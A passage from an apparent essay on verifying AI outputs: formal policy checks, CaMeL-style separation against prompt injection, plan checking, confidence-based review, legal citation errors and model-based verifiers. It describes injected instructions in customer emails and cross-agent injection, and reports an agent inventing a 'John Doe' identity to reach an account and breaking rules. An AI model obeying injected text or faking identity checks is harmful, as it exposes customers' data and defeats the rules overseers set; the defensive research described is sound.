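Amazon sells a service that checks ordinary sentences against formal rules. *Prove It, Part 1* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), a post on Amazon's cloud-computing site, gives the example of a lending chatbot that tells a customer an 8% deposit is enough for a mortgage when the lender's policy requires 20%. The lender writes down its policy, and the service translates it into formal logic and compares every answer with it. According to the post, the service would have caught the error, identified the broken rule and suggested the right figure before the customer saw the answer.

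The comparison itself is exact. The policy requires a deposit of at least 20%, and the chatbot answered that this customer qualifies with 8%, so a solver can prove that the two contradict each other. But software first has to translate the chatbot's sentence into a formal statement, and if the translation leaves out the deposit, the solver can't detect the contradiction. The check also doesn't verify the facts about the customer. If the chatbot misreads an 8% deposit as 20%, its answer agrees with the policy and passes.

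Buliani and colleagues contrast "mathematical certainty" with the sampling that companies do now, but give no accuracy figures for the checks. In its August 2025 launch announcement, Amazon advertised verification accuracy of "up to 99%", a best case rather than an average. If that means 99% of answers are judged correctly, a company that checks one answer in each of 100,000 customer conversations a month, the volume in the post's example, would still get about 1,000 wrong verdicts.

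A second Amazon product, Policy in AgentCore, controls actions instead of sentences. It intercepts each request an AI agent makes to use a tool, such as a payment system, and compares it with permission rules that Amazon's customer has set. The guarantee is stronger because a tool request already has named fields and doesn't need to be translated from prose, but it also covers less. The product can stop a shop's agent from paying a shopper more than $200, but it can't determine whether the shop owes the shopper anything.

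### Keeping untrusted text from triggering actions

The model has to read what a customer writes when asking for a refund, and some people will write text designed to make it do something else. This attack, called *prompt injection*, works because a language model receives its instructions and its data in the same stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL separates the two. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

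1. A privileged model sees the user's request but no outside text. It writes the whole plan in advance, as a short program.
2. A quarantined model reads the outside text. It can't use any tools, and it returns only values, such as an order number, which the privileged model never sees.
3. An interpreter runs the plan. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and it checks those labels against a policy before each use of a tool.

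Suppose an employee asks the system to read a customer's email and refund the order it mentions if the order is less than 30 days old. The plan fetches the email, extracts the order number, looks up the order date and refunds the order if it is recent enough. An instruction in the email to send the shop's customer list to a stranger would have no effect, because no step in the plan sends that list anywhere.

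Outside text therefore can't add an action to the plan. It can still change the values the plan uses, for instance by supplying another customer's order number, so the shop also needs a policy requiring that the order belong to the sender. The guarantee assumes that the employee's request is honest and the interpreter works correctly.

This separation makes agents slower and less capable. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL an early completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo, a set of 97 everyday tasks involving email, banking, travel and office messages. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as without a defence. *AttriGuard* (2026), which used different models and measured time while the agents were under attack, found running times 10 to 100 times as long as those of an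 undefended agent.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, the October 2026 follow-up by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, tested newer models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On 112 professional tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The rate fell by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

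Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the benefit on an extended version of AgentDojo with planted attacks. The average success rate of attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. The few that still worked relied on one agent copying text it had read into a message to a second agent, which treated the whole message as an instruction. The system as a whole therefore had no guarantee, even though each agent kept its own. The researchers then made agents pass such text separately from instructions. After that, none of 949 attacks on each model succeeded, but the agents' average success rate on the professional tasks fell by another 3.2 points.

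Without any of these defences, 1.5% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. So for the strongest models, CaMeL could prevent few attacks on this benchmark, and it substantially reduced the number of tasks completed. The case for using it depends on attacks that the benchmark doesn't include. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attacks adapted to a particular model have had some success against every leading model tested that way.

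Planning everything in advance is harder when an agent works by looking at a screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write plans that anticipate cookie banners, failed clicks and other surprises. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. They also found that a misleading screen can send the agent down the wrong branch of a plan. The guarantee doesn't prevent this error, because the privileged model wrote that branch.

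### Fewer approvals for people to give

Tracking where an agent's data came from can reduce how often a person must approve its actions, a benefit that completion rates don't measure. Many agents ask for approval before every action with consequences, such as sending an email. An agent that tracks its data needs to ask only when an action breaks a policy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that on AgentDojo, basic tracking reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5, for example from 30 to 20, with no loss in completed tasks. The paper's own agent, which takes the policies into account when it plans, reduced them by a factor of up to 1.9.

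Kolluri and colleagues also point out that earlier comparisons were unfair to secure agents. Those studies gave the secure agent no human help and counted every blocked action as a failure, but assumed that someone would approve every action the ordinary agent took.

Part of the saving comes from combining approvals. If an email lists ten jobs, the agent can ask a person to approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions, but the person then has to read all ten jobs carefully before agreeing. The study counted approvals, not the time they took, and assumed that people would approve whatever a successful task required. It is good evidence that system design can replace some of the effort of overseeing an agent's actions, but somebody may still have to check the email's content.

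### Checking a plan before it runs

A program can also inspect a plan written in advance. In *Guardians of the Agents* (ACM Queue), the computer scientist Erik Meijer proposes that agents "generate, verify, then execute". The agent writes a complete plan, and a checker proves that the plan obeys the safety rules before any tool runs. One of Meijer's rules forbids any plan in which the contents of a mailbox could reach an address outside the company. Because the checker applies the rule to the plan itself, the rule holds whether the forbidden step came from a hostile email, a misleading tool description or the user.

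A rule for plans can be too weak, as the first specifications for the sorting program were. In Meijer's example, a user asks an agent to delete two text files, and the agent's plan deletes every text file. The plan passes unless the rule also requires all other files to remain. Meijer notes that nobody has formally measured how this kind of planning affects an agent's usefulness, but expects it to help.

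CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, implements a similar idea on top of CaMeL. It converts the plan into a diagram of possible states and examines every path through it, so it can check rules about order and completion. A shop could require that no payment comes before approval, and that every case the system opens eventually closes. When a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path and the model revises its plan before any tool runs, so nothing has to be undone. The checker assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

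Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for a computer security team, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This gap was expected because the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express.

Their test on the 97 AgentDojo tasks, with no attacks and a small model, is more relevant to verification. Both systems completed 42 tasks and both blocked 17. In another 22, both allowed a plan that broke no rules but did not do what the user had asked. Nikolaou and colleagues expect a stronger model to plan better, and it probably would, but the rules did not help identify those 22 failures. CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request, but a language model proposes them, so someone would have to confirm that they match what the user meant.

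### Writing and maintaining the rules

CaMeL needs a policy for each tool, written in code. Tallam and Miller, whose company works on AI security, warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools will accumulate duplicate and inconsistent policies. They suggest keeping shared rules in one place and sorting actions by risk, so that reading a calendar needs only a basic check while a bank transfer needs several people's approval or other strong confirmation. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to document the exact format of every tool's output, because a model that plans in advance can't see the output before it plans. They consider this a modest, one-time job for a given set of tools.

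Engineers who write such rules still need someone else to decide what the rules should be. Amazon's customers define their own policies. Morris and colleagues leave people responsible for whether a contract is right for the clinic, even if AI drafts it. A rule engine is also limited to conditions that code can decide, which made up about two-thirds of the conditions in Rhodes's credit agent.

Afoud and Wu describe a way to improve a set of rules over time. In their pilot, an agent submitted a placeholder instead of an answer, and it passed all seven gates for answers. A model judge caught it, and three lines of code turned that catch into a new gate. They recommend running a judge while a system is under development and converting each recurring catch into a gate where possible. This replaces the expense of judging every run with the one-time work of writing a gate.

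Once the rules exist, their guarantee largely survives changes, as premise 4 requires. Replacing the model doesn't weaken the rule engine or the permission check. If the shop extends its return window to 60 days in December, somebody edits one number and every later decision follows it. Premise 3, that inputs match what the design assumes, holds for some controls and fails for others. CaMeL's limit on actions remains in force when the outside text is hostile, because the design assumes that it may be, but the 30-day rule gives the right answer only if the date is right.

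A new model may misread dates more often than the old one, so the shop still has to sample its work, but only the part the model supplies. Showing that fewer than 3.3% of dates are wrong takes about 90 receipts without an error, the same sample size as for the lender's memos. If comparing a date with a receipt takes 20 seconds, the check takes half an hour, compared with 22.5 hours for the memos.

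## Citations, stated confidence and refusal to answer

A fixed rule can settle whether a refund falls within the return window, but not whether a borrower's largest customers have signed long contracts, because the evidence for that is in the prose of a filing. For claims like the second, engineers can have the model give citations, which show a reviewer where to look, and state its confidence, which helps the reviewer decide which claims to check. The model can also decline to answer and leave the question to a person.

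### Reviewing only the doubtful claims

In *selective prediction*, a system ranks its outputs by confidence, people review those ranked lowest, and the rest are released without review. Reviewing a smaller share saves time but leaves more errors.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 claims, of which 40 are wrong, and the lender can tolerate 10 wrong claims. Reviewers then have to find 30 errors. With a perfect ranking, the wrong claims all come first and reviewers can stop after 30 claims, a review share of 3%. With a ranking no better than random, they have to read about 750 claims to find 30 of the 40 errors, a review share of 75%. Real rankings require a review share between these two.

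These figures assume that reviewers notice every error they read. If they notice only 80%, the review share under a useless ranking rises to 94%. If they notice fewer than 75%, they can't meet the tolerance even by reading everything.

A common measure of a ranking is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0.5.

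### Review shares on financial documents

In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured review shares on six workflows like those financial firms carry out every day. Four language models attempted each workflow in three set-ups. In the plain set-up, the model just did the task. In the second, it also cited a source passage and stated a confidence for each element of its answer, such as a single fee or a single match against a list, and declined to answer where the document didn't support an answer. The third added a second pass in which the model reread its output against the source and corrected it. Ahuja ran each of the 72 combinations of workflow, model and set-up three times and scored 5,093 elements.

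| Workflow | Plain | Citations and confidence | With a second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting fixed fields | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Screening names against a list | 98.8% | 98.8% | 97.5% |
| Reconciling a balance with transactions | 83.3% | 80.2% | 76.0% |
| Classifying clients under EU rules | 88.5% | 88.5% | 89.6% |
| Summarising a filing | 100% | 94.1% | 95.1% |
| Comparing several filings | 86.7% | 88.3% | 89.4% |

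Of the 72 combinations, 57 got everything right in a single demonstration. Only 32 of those also met a stricter standard, which required 99% accuracy across all runs, identical output each time, genuine citations and informative stated confidence. Low accuracy was the most common reason for failing, but three failed only because their output changed between runs.

To find the review share, Ahuja used half the cases to choose a confidence cut-off that would leave errors in at most 1% of elements, then used the other half to test whether the cut-off worked on new cases.

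| Set-up | Review share | Tests that stayed within 1% | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 s |
| Citations and confidence | 48.8% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 s |
| With a second pass | 43.5% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 s |

If a firm has 10,000 elements to check at three minutes each, reviewing them all takes 500 hours. Reviewing 48.8% of them, or 4,880 elements, takes 244 hours, but up to 100 wrong elements may remain.

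The paper's abstract describes the second pass as the only set-up that exceeded the error tolerance. But according to the count in the main text, citations and confidence also exceeded it in three of 20 tests.

Even the 17 successes are weak evidence. The combinations averaged about 71 elements each, so the half used to test the cut-off had about 35. One missed error among 35 is nearly 3%, so a typical test stayed within 1% only if it had no missed errors. Finding no missed errors in a sample of 35 rules out only error rates above about 8%.

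The plain set-up's 100% review rate also overstates how much stated confidence reduces review. Without stated confidence, there is no cut-off for deciding which elements to review, so Ahuja counted every element as needing review, even in field extraction, where every answer was right. A firm could instead review a random share of each workflow, based on its error rate. To reach the 1% tolerance, it would review nothing in field extraction, 94% in reconciliation, and an average of about 49% across the six workflows. The firm would first have to estimate those error rates by sampling, but the average matches the share reached with stated confidence, so much of the reduction may come from knowing which workflows are nearly free of errors.

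The stated confidence was a poor guide, with an average AUC of 0.63 in the second set-up. For summaries of real filings, the task closest to a credit memo, the AUC averaged 0.52 across the set-ups that stated a confidence, which is little better than chance.

Ahuja worked alone and used synthetic documents for four of the six workflows. A script set the correct values first and then generated the documents from them, which avoids most mistakes in the answer key but makes the documents cleaner than real ones.

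The answer key for one client classification case was wrong. It treated the client as meeting the size thresholds for professional status, but the client fell below all of them. The scoring marked two models wrong for giving the right answer, while a third appeared perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. Every automated check passed, and Ahuja found the error only by investigating an implausible result. Somebody therefore has to check the reference answers too.

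A confidence cut-off also doesn't satisfy premise 4, that the guarantee survives changes to the system, because a new model may state its confidence differently. After each change, the firm has to retest the cut-off against correct answers supplied by people. All the remaining errors are in the 51% of elements that nobody reads, so about 2% of those may be wrong. To show that the rate is no higher, people have to check about 150 of these elements and find no errors. This takes seven and a half hours, a small addition to 244 hours. But if the firm gets a new model every month and handles fewer than about 300 elements a month, people would have to check every unread element, and the cut-off would save no time.

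### A second pass by the same model

Having the model check its own work would reduce the review time for 10,000 elements from 244 hours to about 218. Responses also took 2.3 times as long as in the plain set-up, but ten extra seconds of computing usually cost much less than a reviewer's time.

More seriously, the second pass didn't make answers more accurate. Accuracy was lower with self-checking than without it in 11 combinations and higher in 4, though this difference could be due to chance. In hindsight, the smallest review share that would have met the tolerance with the second pass averaged 47.0%. The share actually reviewed was only 43.5%, so part of the apparent saving probably came from reviewing too little.

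The second pass raised the share of cited passages that appeared in the source from 93.3% to 95.2%. Ahuja concludes that the second pass is worth having when a firm's main concern is an audit trail. Even then, a simple program can find the passages missing from the source at almost no cost.

### A real citation can still be wrong

Citations can also shorten each check. If a link to the right passage cut a check from three minutes to one, reviewing those 4,880 elements would take 81 hours instead of 244. These times are only illustrative, because Ahuja didn't time any reviewers.

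Software can easily check whether a cited passage exists, but it makes mistakes. A fifth of the citation failures that Ahuja initially recorded occurred because software had altered the filings while converting them to text. Deciding whether a passage supports the claim is harder. The legal profession has the most public record of what happens when people don't check.

By 2023, companies were selling legal research tools based on *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a library and gives the model relevant documents to use in its answer. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and its competitors made similar claims. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) reported the first preregistered test of such tools. Products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 did without a legal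 library. These figures describe products from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how often today's versions fail.

Retrieval makes it more likely that a cited case exists, but the model can still misread it. A public defender quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking tools that use retrieval whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a real case that doesn't say what the tool claimed. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if the authority supports it for the relevant jurisdiction, date and stage of the proceedings. A lawyer could quote a judgment accurately and still lose the point because the judgment is from another state.

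Newer models haven't steadily improved at citing cases. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false only if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the reference. The share of false citations fell from around 25% for early models to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one false citation at the GPT-4o rate and a 74% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, so these figures don't show how current models perform.

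Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases in each document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to verify. The total checking work could therefore grow even if the error rate fell.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that a public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026, more than half of them from that year. In 933 of the 2,203, someone had cited a real authority for something it didn't support. A program that checks only whether cases exist would miss these errors. The count isn't an error rate, because it partly depends on how many people use AI and how closely courts look for mistakes.

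AI can do some of this checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and added statements by older models about what cases had decided. An agent built on GPT-5 found 84% of the faulty citations, but its combined score implies that about six in ten of the citations it flagged were not faulty. It took an average of 15 steps per excerpt. The agent caught 83% of the misstatements of what a case had decided, but only 53% of the wrong page references, partly because page numbers are hard to find outside commercial databases. It also found several real mistakes in briefs written before language models were in use, so citations written by people need checking too.

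Citations can't reveal omissions, whether in a summary of a filing or in the AI-generated surveys of the law in all fifty US states that LexisNexis sells. The company advertises these surveys as turning weeks of research into minutes, according to *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026). The approach in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) is more promising because it shows reviewers possible omissions as well as unsupported claims. Reviewers can then start from a list of candidates, although the list may be incomplete.

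### Whether people make the easier checks

Shortening a check saves nothing if people skip it. Liu and colleagues report that some lawyers who filed false citations told courts they lacked the time to check them, though lawyers have a reason to give a judge that explanation whether or not it is true.

The earlier break-even calculation suggests that shorter checks should lead to more checking. A 15-minute check was worth doing only if more than 3.3% of memos contained an error. If citations cut the check to five minutes, the threshold falls to 1.1%, so checking can be worthwhile even when the system makes fewer errors.

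In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported experiments that support this prediction. Across five studies, 731 people solved mazes with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. People were less likely to accept a wrong suggestion when its explanation was easier to check, and when they could earn more for a correct answer. They had little reason to use an explanation that took as much effort to check as solving the maze.

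A person can see at a glance that a path runs into a wall, but reading a passage from a judgment takes longer and may require legal training. A citation could also discourage checking if readers assume someone has already checked the claim. Magesh and Surani and Ahuja tested tools rather than their users, so their results can't show whether citations encourage checking more than they discourage it.

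### Why models guess, and why they don't have to

A reviewer would have less to check if models declined to answer whenever they were likely to be wrong. A well-known theorem is sometimes taken to show that this is impossible. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version of the result about birthdays, for facts such as who ate what for lunch. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

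1. Suppose half of the lunch reports in the training text appear only once.
2. A statistical rule developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good says that the share of reports seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next report will be new. About half of future reports will therefore be new.
3. A calibrated model produces new reports about as often as real text does, so about half of its lunch reports will be new.
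4. Nothing in the training text shows which new reports are true, and there are far more false lunches than real ones. Nearly all of the model's new reports will be false.

The general result is a lower limit:

share of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

"Calibrated" here describes how often the model generates a statement, whereas earlier it described how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

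The theorem covers less than its title suggests. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for errors about arithmetic or about facts that appear many times in the training text. They also saw no clear statistical reason for a model to misreport a document it has been given, because software could compare the answer with the document and discard the errors. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a model must sometimes copy the wrong debt figure from a filing. *Innovation* (2026), which extends the mathematics, adds that one version of the limit no longer rules anything out when the training text is large enough compared with the number of statements missing from it.

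Kalai and Vempala had already warned in 2023 against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues argued more directly in 2025 that it is inevitable only for base models, which have been through just the first stage of training. Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers whatever those cover and otherwise says "I don't know", so it never hallucinates. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't calibrated in the sense the theorem requires.

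Later training can teach a language model to abstain too, but it can also make the model's confidence, which reviewers need, less reliable. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's confidence was well calibrated after the first stage of training and less well calibrated after later training.

To discourage guessing, Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a chance *c* of being right, answering earns on average

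*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *c* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points.

A firm can work out its own target from the time a right answer saves and the harm a wrong one does. Suppose an analyst takes 15 minutes to look up a fact, and relying on a wrong answer does harm equivalent to 600 minutes of work. A right answer saves 15 minutes, while a wrong one loses 585 after subtracting the 15 saved on the lookup. That loss is 39 times the gain, so the model should answer only when it is more than 97.5% likely to be right.

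### What fewer guesses cost

Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know an answer. Its *hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave wrong answers to half of the questions it didn't get right, not that half of its answers were wrong.

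The rates varied widely in autumn 2026. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

The table shows what the published scores imply for every 100 questions. Rounding affects some of the totals.

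| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | About 57% | 79 | 12 | 9 | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |

Argon gives 10 fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.2, but also 31 fewer right ones. For someone who doesn't check the answers, Argon is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right one does good. That person also has to look up the 50 answers that Argon withholds or leaves incomplete, which replaces some of the work of checking answers with the work of finding them.

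With the figures in the lookup example, even Argon guesses too often. Its 48 right answers would save 720 minutes, but its two wrong ones would lose 1,170, so the analyst would be better off looking up all 100 facts. The test consists of difficult questions that models have to answer from memory, and a system that can read the relevant filing should do better.

A low rate isn't evidence of knowledge, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the test, at 8%. The rate also depends on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave that model a rate of 15% in September, on an earlier version of the test, and 4% on the version used in October.

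A single net score can hide the trade-off between answering more questions correctly and avoiding wrong answers. In the September results, Argon answered 50% of questions correctly and GPT-6 Astra answered 63%, but Astra also gave about 11 more wrong answers per hundred questions. Their net scores were nearly equal, at 42 and 43, because each wrong answer cancels one right answer. That weighting suits few professional uses.

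Some of the incentives that Kalai and colleagues criticised are changing. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the firm's main index and avoiding guesses counts for another 5%. Under these weights, a model that answers 60 of every 100 questions correctly and declines the rest would raise its expected index score by answering one more only if that answer was more than about 56% likely to be right. That threshold is much lower than the 97.5% in the lookup example, but a test that counts only right answers rewards guessing however unlikely the guess is to be right.

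### When the right answer is missing

Models also guess when they only need to reject the options they are given. Demir tested this with passages from American court opinions that cite an earlier case. Each model saw a passage with the description of the earlier case's holding removed, and had to choose the right holding from five options or answer that none applied. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case.

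On those questions, six language models picked a wrong holding between 38% and 86% of the time. All six were relatively cheap, and those with adjustable reasoning used a low setting, so the leading models might do better. The result still matters for legal tools because searches often miss the right case, and the model then has to detect that none of the cases it was given fit.

Demir also tested four *decision models*, which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious one, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the questions that had no right one. The best language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so in 38%. But Jev also declined 26% of the questions that did have a right holding, while every language model declined fewer than 8%.

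On the questions with no right holding, Jev made about 130 fewer wrong choices than Gemini. On the others, it declined unnecessarily at least 660 more times than Gemini did. Users would therefore have to do at least five unnecessary lookups for each wrong citation avoided. A lawyer who could be fined for a false citation might gladly accept that, but someone doing background reading might not. A decision model gives a probability for each option, so users can set their own threshold to make it more or less cautious.

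Demir also combined the two kinds of model, accepting Gemini's answer only if a decision model had chosen the same option and sending the question to a person if the models disagreed. This halved the number of wrong citations.

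## Using another model as the checker

Demir's combination works when the two models make different mistakes, because a disagreement then suggests that one of them is wrong. It does not need an exact specification or a certificate, so developers can also use it on outputs that no program can check. They do this in three main ways.

A model can judge a finished answer. In the lender's case, the model would read the memo and the filing, then accept the memo or list its faults. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes several variants. The model that wrote the answer can criticise and revise it, or a larger and more expensive model can criticise it. In a debate, two models argue and revise their answers before a judge decides.

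A verifier can also check an agent's work between steps. Before the agent emails the borrower or releases funds, the verifier reads the proposed action and either approves it or sends it back with a reason.

With repeated sampling, the system generates several answers and a verifier filters out the ones it classifies as wrong. A simpler version called self-consistency picks the most common answer, without a separate verifier.

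All of this is oversight effort, but it costs computing instead of human time, so it saves money only if people then check less.

### The price of one verifier

Ro and colleagues measured how much time and cost a single verifier adds to a single output. In the worst cases, it multiplied the response time by 28.9 on instruction-following tasks and the cost by 53.2 on coding tasks. These multiples are probably so high partly because the model that produced the outputs was small and cheap, with 8 billion parameters, while one of the verifiers used a model with 70 billion.

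Even at the highest multiple, a verifier can cost less than a person. If drafting a memo costs 10 cents in computing, 53.2 times that is $5.32, while a 15-minute check by an analyst at $100 an hour costs $25. The verifier would pay for itself if it made the analyst's check unnecessary for more than about a fifth of memos. If the analyst still checks every memo, the verifier saves money only by preventing errors that would cost more to fix later.

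More expensive verifiers weren't always more accurate. Verification sometimes made answers worse, because redundant checks introduced conflicting judgements. Most verifiers left well over half of the outputs unchanged on instruction, coding and maths tasks.

Ro and colleagues built Sherlock, a system that saves money by verifying only some steps of a workflow. They introduced faults into more than 100 workflows to find which steps mattered most. Errors in the last step did the most damage because no later step could correct them. Errors in the first step were the next most damaging, since a misread request can affect everything that follows. Sherlock therefore verifies the last step, then the first, then those that combine the most inputs, until it reaches its budget. A small trained model chooses the type of verifier for each step. Accuracy rose by an average of 18.3% compared with no verification.

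Sherlock also starts the next steps while the verifier is still working, and discards them if the verifier finds a fault. This cut the average time to a verified result by 22% to 49%, depending on the benchmark. This approach only suits steps that a system can undo, so a lender could use it for drafting a paragraph but not for sending an email to the borrower.

### Blocked actions and unfinished tasks

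When a verifier blocks an agent's action, the agent still has to find an acceptable way to finish the job. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two small models do this when serving simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The agents had to change bookings and orders while following written rules, such as confirming a customer's identity first.

A plain agent acted directly. In the verified version, the same model planned and proposed each action, then checked it against the rules, with up to three attempts. "Success within the rules" means the agent finished the task without breaking any rules.

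| Model and setting | Tokens, compared with the plain agent | Success, plain → verified | Success within the rules, plain → verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 2.8 times | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 2.6 times | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 2.2 times | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.0 times | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

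The extra tokens went to planning as well as to the verifier. Overall success barely changed, and success within the rules stayed very low, peaking at 5.3% in a version whose verifier had only general instructions.

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's rule-breaking proposals in the shop. Yet in about a fifth of those runs, the agent still finished the task by breaking a rule. The system let the last proposal through after three rejections, but this happened in only 28 of 1,980 runs across the whole study, too few to explain these violations. The verifier probably missed many of the violations that a later audit counted.

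Most of this model's violations in the shop involved made-up identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The test system accepted this and gave the agent access to an account. A verifier that reads only the proposed action could easily mistake this lookup for a proper identity check.

Sah and colleagues suggest using ordinary code to reject any identifier that didn't appear earlier in the session. They haven't tested this, but the check would take very little compute and wouldn't depend on a model detecting the error. It wouldn't help agents recover from a rejection, which they managed only about 5% to 21% of the time. Stronger models would probably recover more often.

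### When a verifier saves a person's time

Verifiers did much better in chip design. *A3D* (Nallathambi, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that finds the slowest part of a scientific program and designs a circuit to run it. To measure what each part of the system contributes, the researchers repeated one stage many times, in which six specialist agents rewrite code into a form that chip-design software accepts. Every run used the same piece of code, which calculates forces between atoms.

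| | Without verifiers | With a verifier after each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed | 45 of 60 | 29 of 30 |
| Cost per run | $4.07 | $7.33 |
| Cost per successful run | $5.43 | $7.58 |
| Average time per run | 23 min | 37 min |

Verifiers add $2.15 to the cost of each success, but cut failures from one run in four to one in 30 (one in 33 if the pass rate is rounded to 97%, as in the paper). Suppose a person has to deal with every failed run, at a cost of *h* dollars each. The average cost per run is then

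without verifiers: 4.07 + 0.250*h*

with verifiers: 7.33 + 0.033*h*

The two are equal when *h* is about $15, or nine minutes of work at $100 an hour. A specialist would probably need longer than that to find out why a hardware conversion failed, so the verifiers are worth their cost if the alternative is human help.

The estimate is rough because only one run with verifiers failed. If the true pass rate with verifiers were 83%, the bottom of the paper's 95% range, the break-even point would be about $39, or 23 minutes.

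But the system may not need a person after a failure. Ordinary software determined whether each run had passed by checking that the new code compiled, reproduced known results and got through the chip-design tool, so the version without verifiers could try again.

With up to three attempts, that version would cost $5.34 on average and leave 1.6% of jobs for a person, compared with $7.33 and 3.3% for the version with verifiers. Retrying would also be faster, at about 31 minutes on average instead of 37. The retry estimates assume that each attempt has the same chance of passing, which is reasonable because the experiment repeated the same job from the same starting point. On harder code, every attempt might fail for the same reason, and a verifier's feedback would then be more useful.

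Some of the verifiers could also be removed, since those in three of the six steps never rejected anything. However, Nallathambi and colleagues found that one of those three steps did need a verifier on a more complicated piece of code.

### Sampling until something passes

Retrying works well in this example because exact tests decide which results pass. If a model makes that decision, some wrong answers get through.

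Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of drafts are right, and that a judge accepts 90% of right drafts and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 drafts, it accepts 54 right ones and 8 wrong ones. If the system keeps writing drafts until the judge accepts one, the user gets a right draft 87% of the time (54 of 62). Allowing more attempts doesn't raise that figure, because each new draft gives the judge another chance to accept a wrong one.

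On a harder task, only 10% of drafts might be right. Out of 100 drafts, the same judge would accept 9 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so two-thirds of the accepted drafts would be wrong. With an exact checker, it would take ten drafts on average to get one accepted, but every accepted draft would meet the specification.

Picking the highest-scoring draft from a large batch has a similar problem. The more drafts there are, the more likely it is that one of them is wrong in a way the judge rates highly.

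### Models that make the same mistakes

A panel of judges would catch more errors than a single judge if its members made different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the most common choice among 100 people.

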